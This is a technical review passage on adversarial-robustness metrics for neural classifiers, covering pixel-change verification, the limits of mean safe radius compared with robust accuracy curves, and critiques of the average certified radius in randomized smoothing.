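An image with n pixels has n!/(t!(n − t)!) sets of t pixels, and each set has (1/h)ᵗ grid points, where h is the grid step. For 20 MNIST images, the first round involves 28 × 28 × 20 = 15,680 one-dimensional minimisation problems. The table shows how the work for one image grows with t when the grid step is 0.25.

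| Pixels changed | Sets, 14 × 14 image | Grid points | Sets, 28 × 28 image | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 784 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 19,110 | 305,760 | 306,936 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 79 million | 80 million | 5.1 billion |

Ruan and colleagues say that computing the sensitivity takes a single query to the network, but that query is a batch containing every grid point for every image.

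They also state that finding the safe radius is NP-hard for this distance. Their proof, in the extended version, only gives the number of evaluations that a full grid search would need, about (1 + 1/h)ⁿ, which shows that this particular algorithm is slow. A proof of NP-hardness has to show that a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve problems already known to be hard. The conclusion is still right for ReLU networks. If every pixel may change, the question becomes whether any valid image receives a different label, and the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues can be adapted to such questions.

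### What the experiments found

The small MNIST network used for the 2.1-pixel result had convolutional layers and a test accuracy of 98.73%. Ruan and colleagues searched sets of up to three pixels on a notebook computer with a consumer graphics card. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image.

After that round the estimate was 1.97, against a final value of 2.1. Ruan and colleagues describe this as an error of less than 7% with very little computation. But the guaranteed error was much larger. A search of single pixels cannot give any image a lower bound above 1, so the average lower bound was at most 1. For the midpoint to be 1.97, the average upper bound must have been at least 2.94. The error bound was therefore at least 0.97 pixels, or about half the estimate. The midpoint was close to the final value, but nobody could have known this without the later rounds.

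They also followed one difficult image for which the first upper bound was 27 pixels. They write that the uncertainty fell from 26 to 1 in the second round. The 26 is the full gap between the bounds (27 − 1), but they define the error bound as half the gap, which is 13 here.

For full-size MNIST images, they used a larger network with tens of thousands of hidden neurons and a test accuracy of 99.16%. They sampled 2,400 images and stopped at pairs of pixels. They report tight estimates for most images and give the averages in a plot.

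Another experiment compared seven MNIST networks with different layers on 1,000 test images, again with sets of up to two pixels. Two networks with accuracies of 97.75% and 98.38% had higher robustness estimates than two with 99.13% and 99.41%. Adding a convolutional layer was associated with lower robustness in one comparison, and adding batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals inside the network, was associated with higher robustness in another. The experiment used one trained network per design, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of these results. The ranking also uses the midpoints of the bounds, so it is unproven where the bounds overlap.

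Ruan and colleagues tested the first round alone as an attack, comparing it with five earlier tools on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 it changed 2.62 pixels on average, fewer than any of the other tools. On MNIST it was about as good as the attack by Carlini and Wagner and 100 times as fast. The average number of pixels changed on each dataset is an upper bound on the mean adversarial distance, and this bound requires no proof about the remaining pixel values.

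The tests on ImageNet networks provide much weaker evidence because they used one photograph and only single-pixel searches. VGG-16 had the highest robustness value of the five networks, 15, but the search could not have proved that changing more than one pixel was safe.

### What the "provable guarantees" cover

With the lower bound repaired, the method would guarantee that the exact average for the given test images lies between the two averaged bounds after every round, and that the bounds eventually meet. They must meet because an image has finitely many pixels, so as t grows, the search either reaches the size of the smallest change that alters the label or runs out of pixels.

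The bounds meet for the whole test set only once they meet for its most robust image. If one 14 by 14 image has a safe radius of 10, the search must check about 18 quadrillion sets of ten pixels before that image's lower bound is exact. Ruan and colleagues stopped at three pixels, by which point the bounds had converged for most images.

The guarantee covers only the average for these images, not the worst case. For four images with safe radii of 0, 0, 1 and 7, the mean is 2, but the worst case is 0. An evaluator who wants the worst case can find the smallest individual radius using what the algorithm already computes. A repaired first round would identify every image for which changing just one pixel can produce an adversarial example on the grid.

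### Verification for changed pixels in 2026

Later verifiers avoid both the grid and the separate check of every set. Many of them use covering designs, collections of larger pixel groups chosen so that every small set lies inside at least one group. For example, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the network is safe when every pixel in a group may change, it is also safe for each pair in that group, so three proofs replace six. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a verifier that allows groups of different sizes. CoVerD proved images safe 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Calzone, for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five.

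The verifier in *FocusBranch* can also specify only a few of the changed pixels. If five pixels may change, it can try to prove that the network is safe whenever pixels 12 and 40 are among them. One such proof covers about 79 million sets of five pixels on an MNIST image.

To attempt the proof, the verifier computes a linear lower bound on the margin between the original label and each other label. The bound is valid for all brightness values. Each pixel contributes to it separately, so its minimum is easy to find by combining the most harmful contributions that the restriction allows. If the result is inconclusive, the verifier divides the case into smaller ones. It passes any case it cannot divide further to an exact optimisation program. The final proof is valid if that program is correct.

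The success rates fall quickly as more pixels may change. *FocusBranch* gives results for 13 networks, from which the totals for each number of pixels follow:

| Pixels that may change | Cases proved safe | Cases attempted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 952 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 839 | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 641 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 367 | 646 | 56.8% |

The attempted cases exclude misclassified images and images with a known adversarial example within the limit. The shares therefore measure how often the verifier succeeds on images that might be safe, not robust accuracy. Of the five-pixel cases, CoVerD proved 100 safe and an improved version proved 375.

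These results can also bound a mean safe radius. One convolutional MNIST network with 3,604 neurons classified 94 of 100 test images correctly. The verifier proved 84 of them safe for three changed pixels, 74 for four, 67 for five and 55 for six. Another seven images had no known adversarial example at six pixels but were not proved safe. For three, four and five pixels, the verifier proved every image safe unless it had a known adversarial example.

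The sum of the safe radii equals the number of images with a radius of at least 1, plus the number with a radius of at least 2, and so on. If radii above 6 are counted as 6, the sum is at least 84 + 84 + 84 + 74 + 67 + 55 = 448 and at most 94 + 94 + 84 + 74 + 67 + 62 = 475. Dividing by 94 gives a capped mean between 4.77 and 5.05 pixels. The uncapped mean is also at least 4.77, but it has no useful upper bound, because up to 62 images could have radii well above 6.

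The successful proofs for this network took about 3.5 hours in total on a server with four high-end graphics processors. For the largest network in the study, which had 34,688 neurons, the verifier attempted proofs only for three changed pixels. It proved eight of nine images safe, at an average of 13 minutes each.

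## What a mean of radii shows and hides

The share of test inputs whose safe radius is larger than r falls as the perturbation size r grows. The mean safe radius is the area under the curve of this share plotted against r. Curves with very different shapes can have the same area, so the mean alone does not determine how many inputs have a small safe radius.

### The mean as an area

Write S(r) for the share of test inputs whose safe radius exceeds r. Then

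(1/n) Σ rᵢ = ∫ S(r) dr, with r running from 0 upwards.

Each of the n test inputs defines a function of r that is 1 for r below the input's safe radius rᵢ and 0 from there on. The region under this function is a rectangle of height 1 and width rᵢ, so its area is rᵢ. S(r) is the average of these n functions, so the area under S is the average of the n radii. The same identity holds for the population mean if S(r) is the probability that a random input has a safe radius above r.

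Five images with radii of 0.1, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.6 have a mean of 1.0. Their curve stays at 1 until r = 0.1 and then drops by 0.2 at each radius, so the area is

1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.0.

### Robust accuracy and misclassified inputs

S(r) is almost the same as robust accuracy at r, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to size r. They differ in how they treat inputs that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defines a curve for each convention. The robustness curve gives the share of inputs for which the network gives some point within ε a wrong label, so a misclassified input counts as a failure even at ε = 0. The margin curve gives the share for which some point within ε gets a different label from the one the network gives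 the input itself. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robustness curve, and S is 1 minus the margin curve, apart from inputs whose radius is exactly ε.

The choice can change the mean considerably. Suppose the network misclassifies the fifth image above, which has radius 1.6. Keeping its radius gives a mean of 1.0. Counting it as zero gives 3.4/5 = 0.68, which is the area under the robust accuracy curve. Leaving it out gives 3.4/4 = 0.85.

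*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which presents a method for training classifiers to have large certified radii, counts misclassified inputs as having a radius of zero. Bosman and colleagues leave them out of the mean. Their least accurate MNIST network classified 76 of 100 test images correctly and had a mean radius of 0.027 over those 76. Counting the other 24 as zero would lower the mean to 0.021.

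### Different curves, misleading means

The three invented networks below have the same mean safe radius, 0.05.

| Safe radii | Robust at ε = 0.03 | Robust at ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 for every input | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 for half the inputs, 0 for the rest | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 for one input in eight, 0 for the rest | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A model with a higher mean can also fail on more inputs at a given ε. Suppose model A has a safe radius of 0.10 on nine inputs and 0 on the tenth, while model B has 0.05 on all ten. A's mean is 0.09 and B's is 0.05. At ε = 0.03, A fails on one input and B on none. At ε = 0.07, A still fails on only one, but B fails on all ten.

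The difference between two networks' mean safe radii is the net area between their curves. Up to r = 0.05, A's curve is 0.1 lower than B's, which reduces A's mean by 0.005 relative to B's. From 0.05 to 0.10, A's curve is 0.9 higher, which adds 0.045. A's mean is therefore 0.04 higher, and this advantage comes entirely from perturbations larger than 0.05. Someone who expects perturbations of at most 0.03 would not benefit from it and should prefer B.

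A higher mean therefore proves only that one network's curve is higher than the other's at some r. But if a network's curve is at least as high as another's at every r, its mean is at least as high too.

### How little a mean implies about most inputs

Suppose an evaluator knows only that the mean is m and that no radius exceeds B. Let p be the share of inputs with a radius above some smaller value r. Those inputs have radii of at most B, and the others have radii of at most r, so

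m ≤ pB + (1 − p)r.

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (m − r)/(B − r).

If the mean radius is m = 0.05 and no radius exceeds B = 0.4, the bound guarantees a radius above r = 0.01 for only 0.04/0.39, or about 10%, of the inputs, even though 0.01 is a fifth of the mean. No better bound is possible from this information, because a network with radii of 0.4 on that fraction of the inputs and 0.01 on the rest would have exactly this mean.

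Guaranteeing a radius above 0.01 for 90% of the inputs in this way would require a mean of at least 0.361, close to the maximum of 0.4. A looser upper bound on the radius weakens the guarantee. If the evaluator knows only that an L∞ distance on MNIST cannot exceed 1, a mean of 0.05 guarantees a radius above 0.01 for just 4% of inputs.

The mean is more informative about how many inputs can have a large radius. If the mean is m, at most a fraction m/r of the inputs can have a radius of r or more, because no radius is negative. With a mean of 0.05, for example, at most a quarter of the inputs have a radius of 0.20 or more, the median is at most 0.10, and the smallest radius is at most 0.05.

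### The median, the minimum and low quantiles

The median is the middle radius when the radii are sorted. A few very robust inputs cannot pull it up, and it is easier to bound when some searches fail. In the earlier example with three MNIST images, a failed attack on image C raised the upper bound on the mean from 0.060 to 0.374, but it would raise the upper bound on the median only from 0.058 to 0.070.

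But the median does not show how small the radii are in the least robust half of the inputs. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of language models that detect attacks on computer networks, the median certified radius on one dataset rose from 0.456 to 0.958 when the method used four times as much noise. But the share of inputs correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.05 fell from 76% to 67%. On another dataset, the median was 0.139 and that share was 8%. With a median of 0.139, at least half the inputs have radii above 0.05, so the two figures cannot refer to the same inputs counted in the same way.

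The minimum safe radius measures how fragile the worst test input is. In *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) call the minimum "worst-case robustness" and the mean "mean-case robustness". They illustrate the difference with two straight lines that both separate two classes of points. The line with the larger mean distance to the points has the smaller minimum distance.

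They also point out that the minimum is very sensitive to which inputs are in the set, since removing the one with the smallest radius would probably change it. For one network, Bosman and colleagues recorded a minimum radius of 0.001 on the training images and 0.011 on the test images, while the means were 0.072 and 0.067. If misclassified inputs count as zero, the minimum is 0 for any network that makes even one mistake on the set.

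One compromise is to report a low quantile, such as the 5% quantile, which is the radius that about 95% of the inputs reach or exceed. An evaluator can read it from the same curve as robust accuracy, by picking the share of inputs and finding the perturbation size instead of picking the size and finding the share. For model A above, the 5% quantile is 0, which shows the fragile input that the mean of 0.09 hides. With 100 test inputs, though, a 5% quantile depends on about five of them.

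### Robust accuracy at one perturbation size

Robust accuracy at a fixed ε is the usual alternative to the mean. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one perturbation size.

Ranking networks by their robust accuracy at a single perturbation size can be misleading. Risse and colleagues compared networks that had the same architecture but were trained differently on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates for L∞ perturbations into robust accuracies. The true accuracies could be lower, because they used attacks, which can miss adversarial examples.

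| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin training plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for two distances at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255 and last at 8/255. Testing at a few more sizes does not solve this problem in general. Risse and colleagues prove that, for any two finite lists of perturbation sizes with no size in common, one can find a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in one list and the second is more robust at every size in the other. They recommend publishing the whole curve of robustness against perturbation size.

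A fixed ε also gives developers a target. For two networks trained to resist perturbations of 0.1, the curves changed slope at about 0.1, which Risse and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting to that size. In an extreme case, if training raised the radius of all ten inputs in a test set from 0.09 to 0.11, robust accuracy at 0.1 would rise from 0% to 100%, while the mean radius would rise by only 0.02.

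### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues split the information below a threshold ε into two statistics. Writing ρ for the distance from a random input to its nearest adversarial example, they define

- adversarial frequency as P(ρ ≤ ε), the probability that an input has an adversarial example within ε;
- adversarial severity as E[ρ | ρ ≤ ε], the average distance among only those inputs that fail.

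A smaller severity value is worse, because the adversarial examples are closer. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency usually more important than severity, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time. They use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

In one of their experiments, the two statistics disagree. They retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples twice, first using the search by Szegedy and colleagues and then using their own. They set ε to 20 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Measured with the Szegedy search, the first network had the lower frequency, 0.99% against 1.12%, but its adversarial examples were closer, averaging 10.9 against 12.2. The curves of the two networks cross. Measured with their own search, which found many more adversarial examples, the second network had a clearly lower frequency, 5.03% against 6.97%.

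Severity can get worse when a network improves. Suppose two inputs fail, with distances of 5 and 19, so the severity is their mean, 12. If retraining moves the second distance from 19 to 25, that input no longer counts as a failure and the severity drops to 5, even though no input has become less robust. This may be why, under the newer search, severity fell from 12.4 in the original network to 11.7 in the second retrained one while frequency fell from 7.15% to 5.03%.

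Combining the two statistics avoids this. If φ is the frequency and μ the severity, the mean distance with every value above ε counted as ε is

ε − φ(ε − μ).

This capped mean is the area under the curve up to ε, and it never falls when distances grow. It is 19.46 for the original MNIST network and 19.58 for the second retrained one, both close to the cap of 20 because few inputs fail. It is 9.4 for a CIFAR-10 network with a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82.

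Later papers sometimes drop the condition from the definition of severity. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes adversarial severity as the expected distance over all inputs, with no ε, so its severity is the population mean.

### Crossing curves in verified networks

The networks that Bosman and colleagues verified show the same pattern as models A and B, but here the evidence comes from proofs rather than attacks. The table compares two of their conventionally trained MNIST networks on correctly classified training images.

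| | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean recorded radius | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Smallest recorded radius | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

The network relu_4_1024 has by far the higher mean of the two networks and the highest median of all 12, but it is the less robust of the two at a perturbation size of 0.012, which many other studies use. Across the 12 networks, Bosman and colleagues saw no clear relationship between the minimum and the median.

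Two networks can also have nearly equal means when one is more robust to small perturbations and the other to large ones. Another network, net_256x6, had a mean of 0.071, just below the 0.073 of relu_4_1024, but relu_4_1024 was more robust for ε below 0.06 and net_256x6 for ε of 0.08 and above. relu_4_1024 was more robust than the network nn at every ε, so it ranks at least as high as nn by the mean, the median and robust accuracy at any ε.

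### Do the radii follow a log-normal distribution?

If the radii always followed a known type of distribution, a mean and a standard deviation would be enough to reconstruct the whole curve. Bosman and colleagues tested whether the radii are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. On the test images, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution for 11 of the 12 networks. They suggest that it should therefore be possible to determine a network's robustness without verifying many inputs.

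The evidence that the radii follow a log-normal distribution is weak. It comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and that of the proposed distribution. In its standard form, at the 5% significance level, the test rejects the proposed distribution if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of images. For 100 images, that is 13.6 percentage points. Many skewed distributions differ from a log-normal one by much less than that and would also pass. If the evaluator fits the log-normal curve to the same images, the gap shrinks further and a wrong distribution passes even more easily.

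The test is least informative about the smallest radii, which matter most for safety. For net_256x6, the recorded radii on the training images had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035. A log-normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one image in a million below 0.003. Yet one of only 97 images had a recorded radius of 0.001, so its true radius was below 0.003 unless the verifier left a query unresolved. A single image shifts the cumulative curve by about one percentage point, which is far too little for the test to reject the log-normal distribution.

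Bosman and colleagues also computed radii for 400 further training images on five of the networks. These radii looked much like those for the first 100 images, but the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test becoming overly conservative for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. Rounding to the grid could explain part of it. For net_256x6, rounding can shift the curve by about three percentage points, while the rejection threshold for 400 images is 6.8 points. A simpler explanation is that a larger sample makes real departures from a log-normal shape easier to detect.

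The shape does not hold well for other networks either. The study included ten more MNIST networks, four adversarially retrained and six convolutional, and nine of them failed the log-normality test on the test-set images. Bosman and colleagues conclude that most adversarially trained networks do not have log-normal radii.

### The case for a mean

The main advantage of a mean radius is that it doesn't require choosing ε in advance. It also gives a single number for comparing networks whose robust accuracy curves cross. Zhai and colleagues argue for the average certified radius because two models are hard to compare by robust accuracy unless one is better at every radius. On CIFAR-10, their method certified more test images than a rival method at an L2 radius of 0.25 (71% against 67%) but fewer at 0.75 (43% against 47%). Its average certified radius was higher, at 0.556 against 0.538.

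Their results also show the problem with relying on that number. A version of their classifier with more noise averaged 0.792, compared with 0.556 for a version with less noise, but it classified only 45% of the images correctly, compared with 81%. The noisier version certified fewer images at every listed radius up to 0.75. Its average was higher because of radii of 1.0 and above, where the other version certified none. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adds objections specific to that technique.

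Taking the mean still involves a choice about perturbation sizes, because it gives all of them equal weight. If no radius exceeds B, then m/B is the robust accuracy averaged uniformly over ε from 0 to B. An evaluator who cares only about sizes up to some limit can cap the radii at that limit before averaging. With a cap of 0.05, model A has a mean of 0.045 and model B has 0.05, which reverses their order under the uncapped mean. The cap is again a preset ε, but small differences in its value matter less than they do for robust accuracy, because the capped mean does not jump as the cap changes.

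Mean safe radii are comparable only between networks tested on the same data with the same distance. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, switching to another distance only stretches or compresses the curve. But the factor depends on the classifier's weights, so rankings can change. For example, if two linear classifiers with weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 mean of 0.7, their L∞ means are 0.5 and 0.7.

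Datasets differ even more. Risse and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between images from different classes and found a minimum of 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on German traffic signs. If a network classifies the two closest traffic signs correctly, their safe radii can add up to at most 0.07, since otherwise some image between them would need both labels. The two signs therefore cannot both have a radius of 0.05, which would be small for an MNIST digit.

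The evaluator has already computed every radius to get the mean, so they can publish the curve next to it without computing any more. *RRISE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating certified radii, does this for inputs near the certification threshold. It plots the share of these inputs whose radius exceeds each value and also reports their average radius.

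## The average certified radius in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives lower bounds on the safe radius for classifiers that are too large for complete verifiers. It replaces the classifier's answer with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The mean of these bounds over a test set is the average certified radius, or ACR.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Most later work uses the method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out. It starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image makes a noisy copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that the base classifier is most likely to give such a copy. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it:

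1. It classifies 100 noisy copies and notes the most common label, A.
2. It classifies N fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many receive label A.
3. From this count it computes a lower bound on p, the true probability of label A. The bound is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, the program returns label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Otherwise it abstains.

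Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of 100,000 copies receive label A. The lower bound on p is then about 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.26, so the certified L2 radius is about 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63.

The formula comes from the worst-case base classifier. Perturbing the image by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. Among base classifiers that return label A with probability p before the shift, this probability falls the most for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier that starts at p still returns A with at least this probability, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

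The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. The certificate also assumes an exact majority vote, but a system in use has to estimate the vote and abstains when it is too close. In an ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, the system abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can make the system abstain more often.

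The simplified formula also gives no radius when p is below 1/2, even if A is clearly the most likely label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) discusses the fuller formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), where p′ is the probability of the second most likely label. If p = 0.45 and p′ = 0.20, the smoothed classifier is safe within 0.36σ, but the usual procedure abstains. The fuller formula needs bounds on several probabilities at once, which makes each bound looser.

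### How ACR became a standard score

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting the radius as zero for every image that the classifier mislabels or abstains on. Zhai and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with their training method, MACER. Before that, papers mainly reported certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. ACR, which is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, let researchers rank classifiers by one number.

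Sun, Mao, Müller and Vechev reviewed 13 papers published at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2025). All 13 proposed general-purpose smoothing methods and used the certification procedure by Cohen and colleagues. Nine reported the average certified radius (ACR). Ten customised the base classifier and claimed the best results so far, and seven of these relied on ACR for the claim because their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using ACR for randomized smoothing.

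### A classifier that always gives one answer

Their theorem is that a classifier that always gives the same label can exceed any ACR if N is large enough. Take a test set with K classes and let the constant label be the most common one. It is correct for at least 1/K of the images, and on these all N votes agree. The lower bound on p after N unanimous votes is α^(1/N), because if p were any smaller, a unanimous vote would have a probability below α. Therefore

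ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the radius increases without limit. The ACR exceeds a target M once N is greater than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). The published proof inverts this fraction, but the theorem is correct.

The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with N. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it is only 0.38 at σ = 1 and N = 100,000. Reaching 0.844, the highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report for this dataset, would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ noisy copies per image. Adding noise is an easier way to raise the score. The constant classifier ignores its input, so at σ = 10 its ACR is 3.8 with the usual 100,000 copies, whereas that much noise would obscure the image for a real classifier. Comparing methods at the same σ, as most papers do, prevents a method from scoring higher just by using more noise.

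### Rankings that depend on the number of noisy copies

The number of noisy copies, N, limits the certified radius, and an image reaches the limit if all N votes agree. At α = 0.001, the limit is 1.83σ for 200 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. Changing N can therefore change which of two classifiers has the larger average radius.

Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label, and the other labels every image correctly, with p = 0.9. The last row of the table applies the same formulas to the usual N.

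| N | ACR, constant label | ACR, p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The constant classifier leads at 50 copies, trails at 100 and leads again at 200. The gaps at 100 and 200 are below 1%, and the figures assume that exactly 90% of the votes on every image are correct, so random variation in the votes could change the order there. At 100,000 copies the constant classifier clearly leads, scoring about 50% higher than the second classifier despite being wrong on half the images. The second classifier could not exceed 1.28 even with unlimited copies.

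Extra copies raise the certified radius most for images with unanimous votes. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises it by 55% for such an image, but by only about 14% for an image whose top class gets 90% of the votes. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that evaluators can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies with minimal loss. That loss may be acceptable for certifying one model, but using fewer copies could change how models rank by ACR.

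Evaluators have good reason to limit computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* estimates that 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The number of copies per image, N, now varies widely between papers. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes experiments with 10,000 copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on CIFAR-100.

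The network intrusion detectors in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* used only 200 noisy copies of each input. On one dataset, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at σ = 0.5 and 1.826 at σ = 1. Each median is the largest radius that 200 votes can certify at that σ, which requires all the votes to agree, so the medians quadrupled only because σ did. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 100% at all three noise levels.

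### The weight of easy inputs

Sun and colleagues call an input easy if p is close to 1 and hard if p is low. The radius rises much faster with p for easy inputs. At σ = 1 and N = 100,000, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the certified radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. On a hard input, p must rise from 0 to 0.76 to add about as much. The radius stays at zero until p exceeds 0.5, so a training method that increases ACR in small steps is not rewarded for improving an input whose p is 0.2.

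This alone does not show that the average is unfair. ACR is an average of distances, so increasing a radius from 2.3 to 3.0 raises it as much as increasing one from 0 to 0.7. Someone who expects large perturbations may value both increases equally. The imbalance appears when progress is measured by p, and Sun and colleagues note that raising p on easy inputs is not necessarily easier just because it raises ACR more. Experiments were therefore needed to determine whether the use of ACR had led researchers to focus on easy inputs.

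On CIFAR-10, they compared several training methods with plain Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training images. The methods with higher ACR had more test images with p near 1, but also more with p near 0. With Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, easy training images (p above 0.5) had 0.45 times as much influence on the network's parameters as hard ones, measured by the average size of the gradient. With CAT-RS, a 2023 method with the highest ACR of those already published, easy images had 4.28 times as much influence as hard ones.

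### A high ACR from discarding hard images

If a high ACR mostly reflects easy inputs, a method that deliberately neglects hard ones should also achieve it. Sun and colleagues built such a method by making three changes to Gaussian training:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, the program permanently discards training images whose p is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on σ. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
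- Every ten passes, it estimates the certified radii of the remaining images and then shows the network the images with larger radii more often.
- It alters the random noise, without changing its overall size, to find noise that makes the network fail even on easy images.

The table compares the result with Gaussian training and CAT-RS. The last five columns give certified accuracy at each L2 radius, with N = 100,000.

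| σ | Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | New method | 0.564 | 76.6% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 44.6% | 27.1% | 0% |
| | New method | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 0% |
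| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 34.3% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| | New method | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 33.9% | 25.6% | 16.1% |

The new method has the highest ACR at every noise level, but its lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1.0. Over three training runs at σ = 0.25, its ACR averaged 0.561 with a standard deviation of 0.002, no better than CAT-RS's 0.562. On ImageNet, it closed between 85% and 97% of the gap between Gaussian training and the best earlier method.

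At σ = 1.0, the new method's ACR is 58% higher than that of Gaussian training, but its accuracy at radius 0 is 9.5 percentage points lower. The gain comes from large radii. Capping every radius at 0.5 before averaging reverses the order, giving roughly 0.22 for Gaussian training and 0.20 for the new method.

At σ = 0.25, this loss came mainly from altering the noise, which alone lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. Discarding images alone left that accuracy almost unchanged at 81.2%, and it raised both the ACR, from 0.486 to 0.515, and certified accuracy at all the larger radii tested. At σ = 1.0, each of the three changes lowered accuracy at radius 0. The experiment shows that training can reach a record ACR while ignoring 42% of the images, but it does not show that every gain in ACR comes at the expense of hard inputs.

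### Which flaws come from smoothing

Some of these problems would remain even if the evaluator knew every safe radius exactly. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples, so every image it labels correctly has an infinite safe radius, and its mean is infinite on any test set that includes such an image. Restricting the search to valid images bounds the distances but doesn't solve the problem. If Bosman and colleagues had run their MNIST search on a constant classifier, every correctly classified image would have reached 0.399, the top of the grid, and the mean would have been about six times that of their most robust conventional network.

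Capping the radii also stops the ranking in the two-class example from depending on N. With a cap of 1, the constant classifier scores 0.5 for every N in the table, while the classifier with p = 0.9 scores 0.544, 0.756, 0.909 and 1.0.

The dependence on N is specific to smoothing. A slow complete verifier also gives looser bounds when it has less time, but this does not cap the radius at the same value for every image. The steep rise of the radius as p nears 1 is also specific to smoothing, and so is the radius of zero for an image whose most likely label gets fewer than half the votes.

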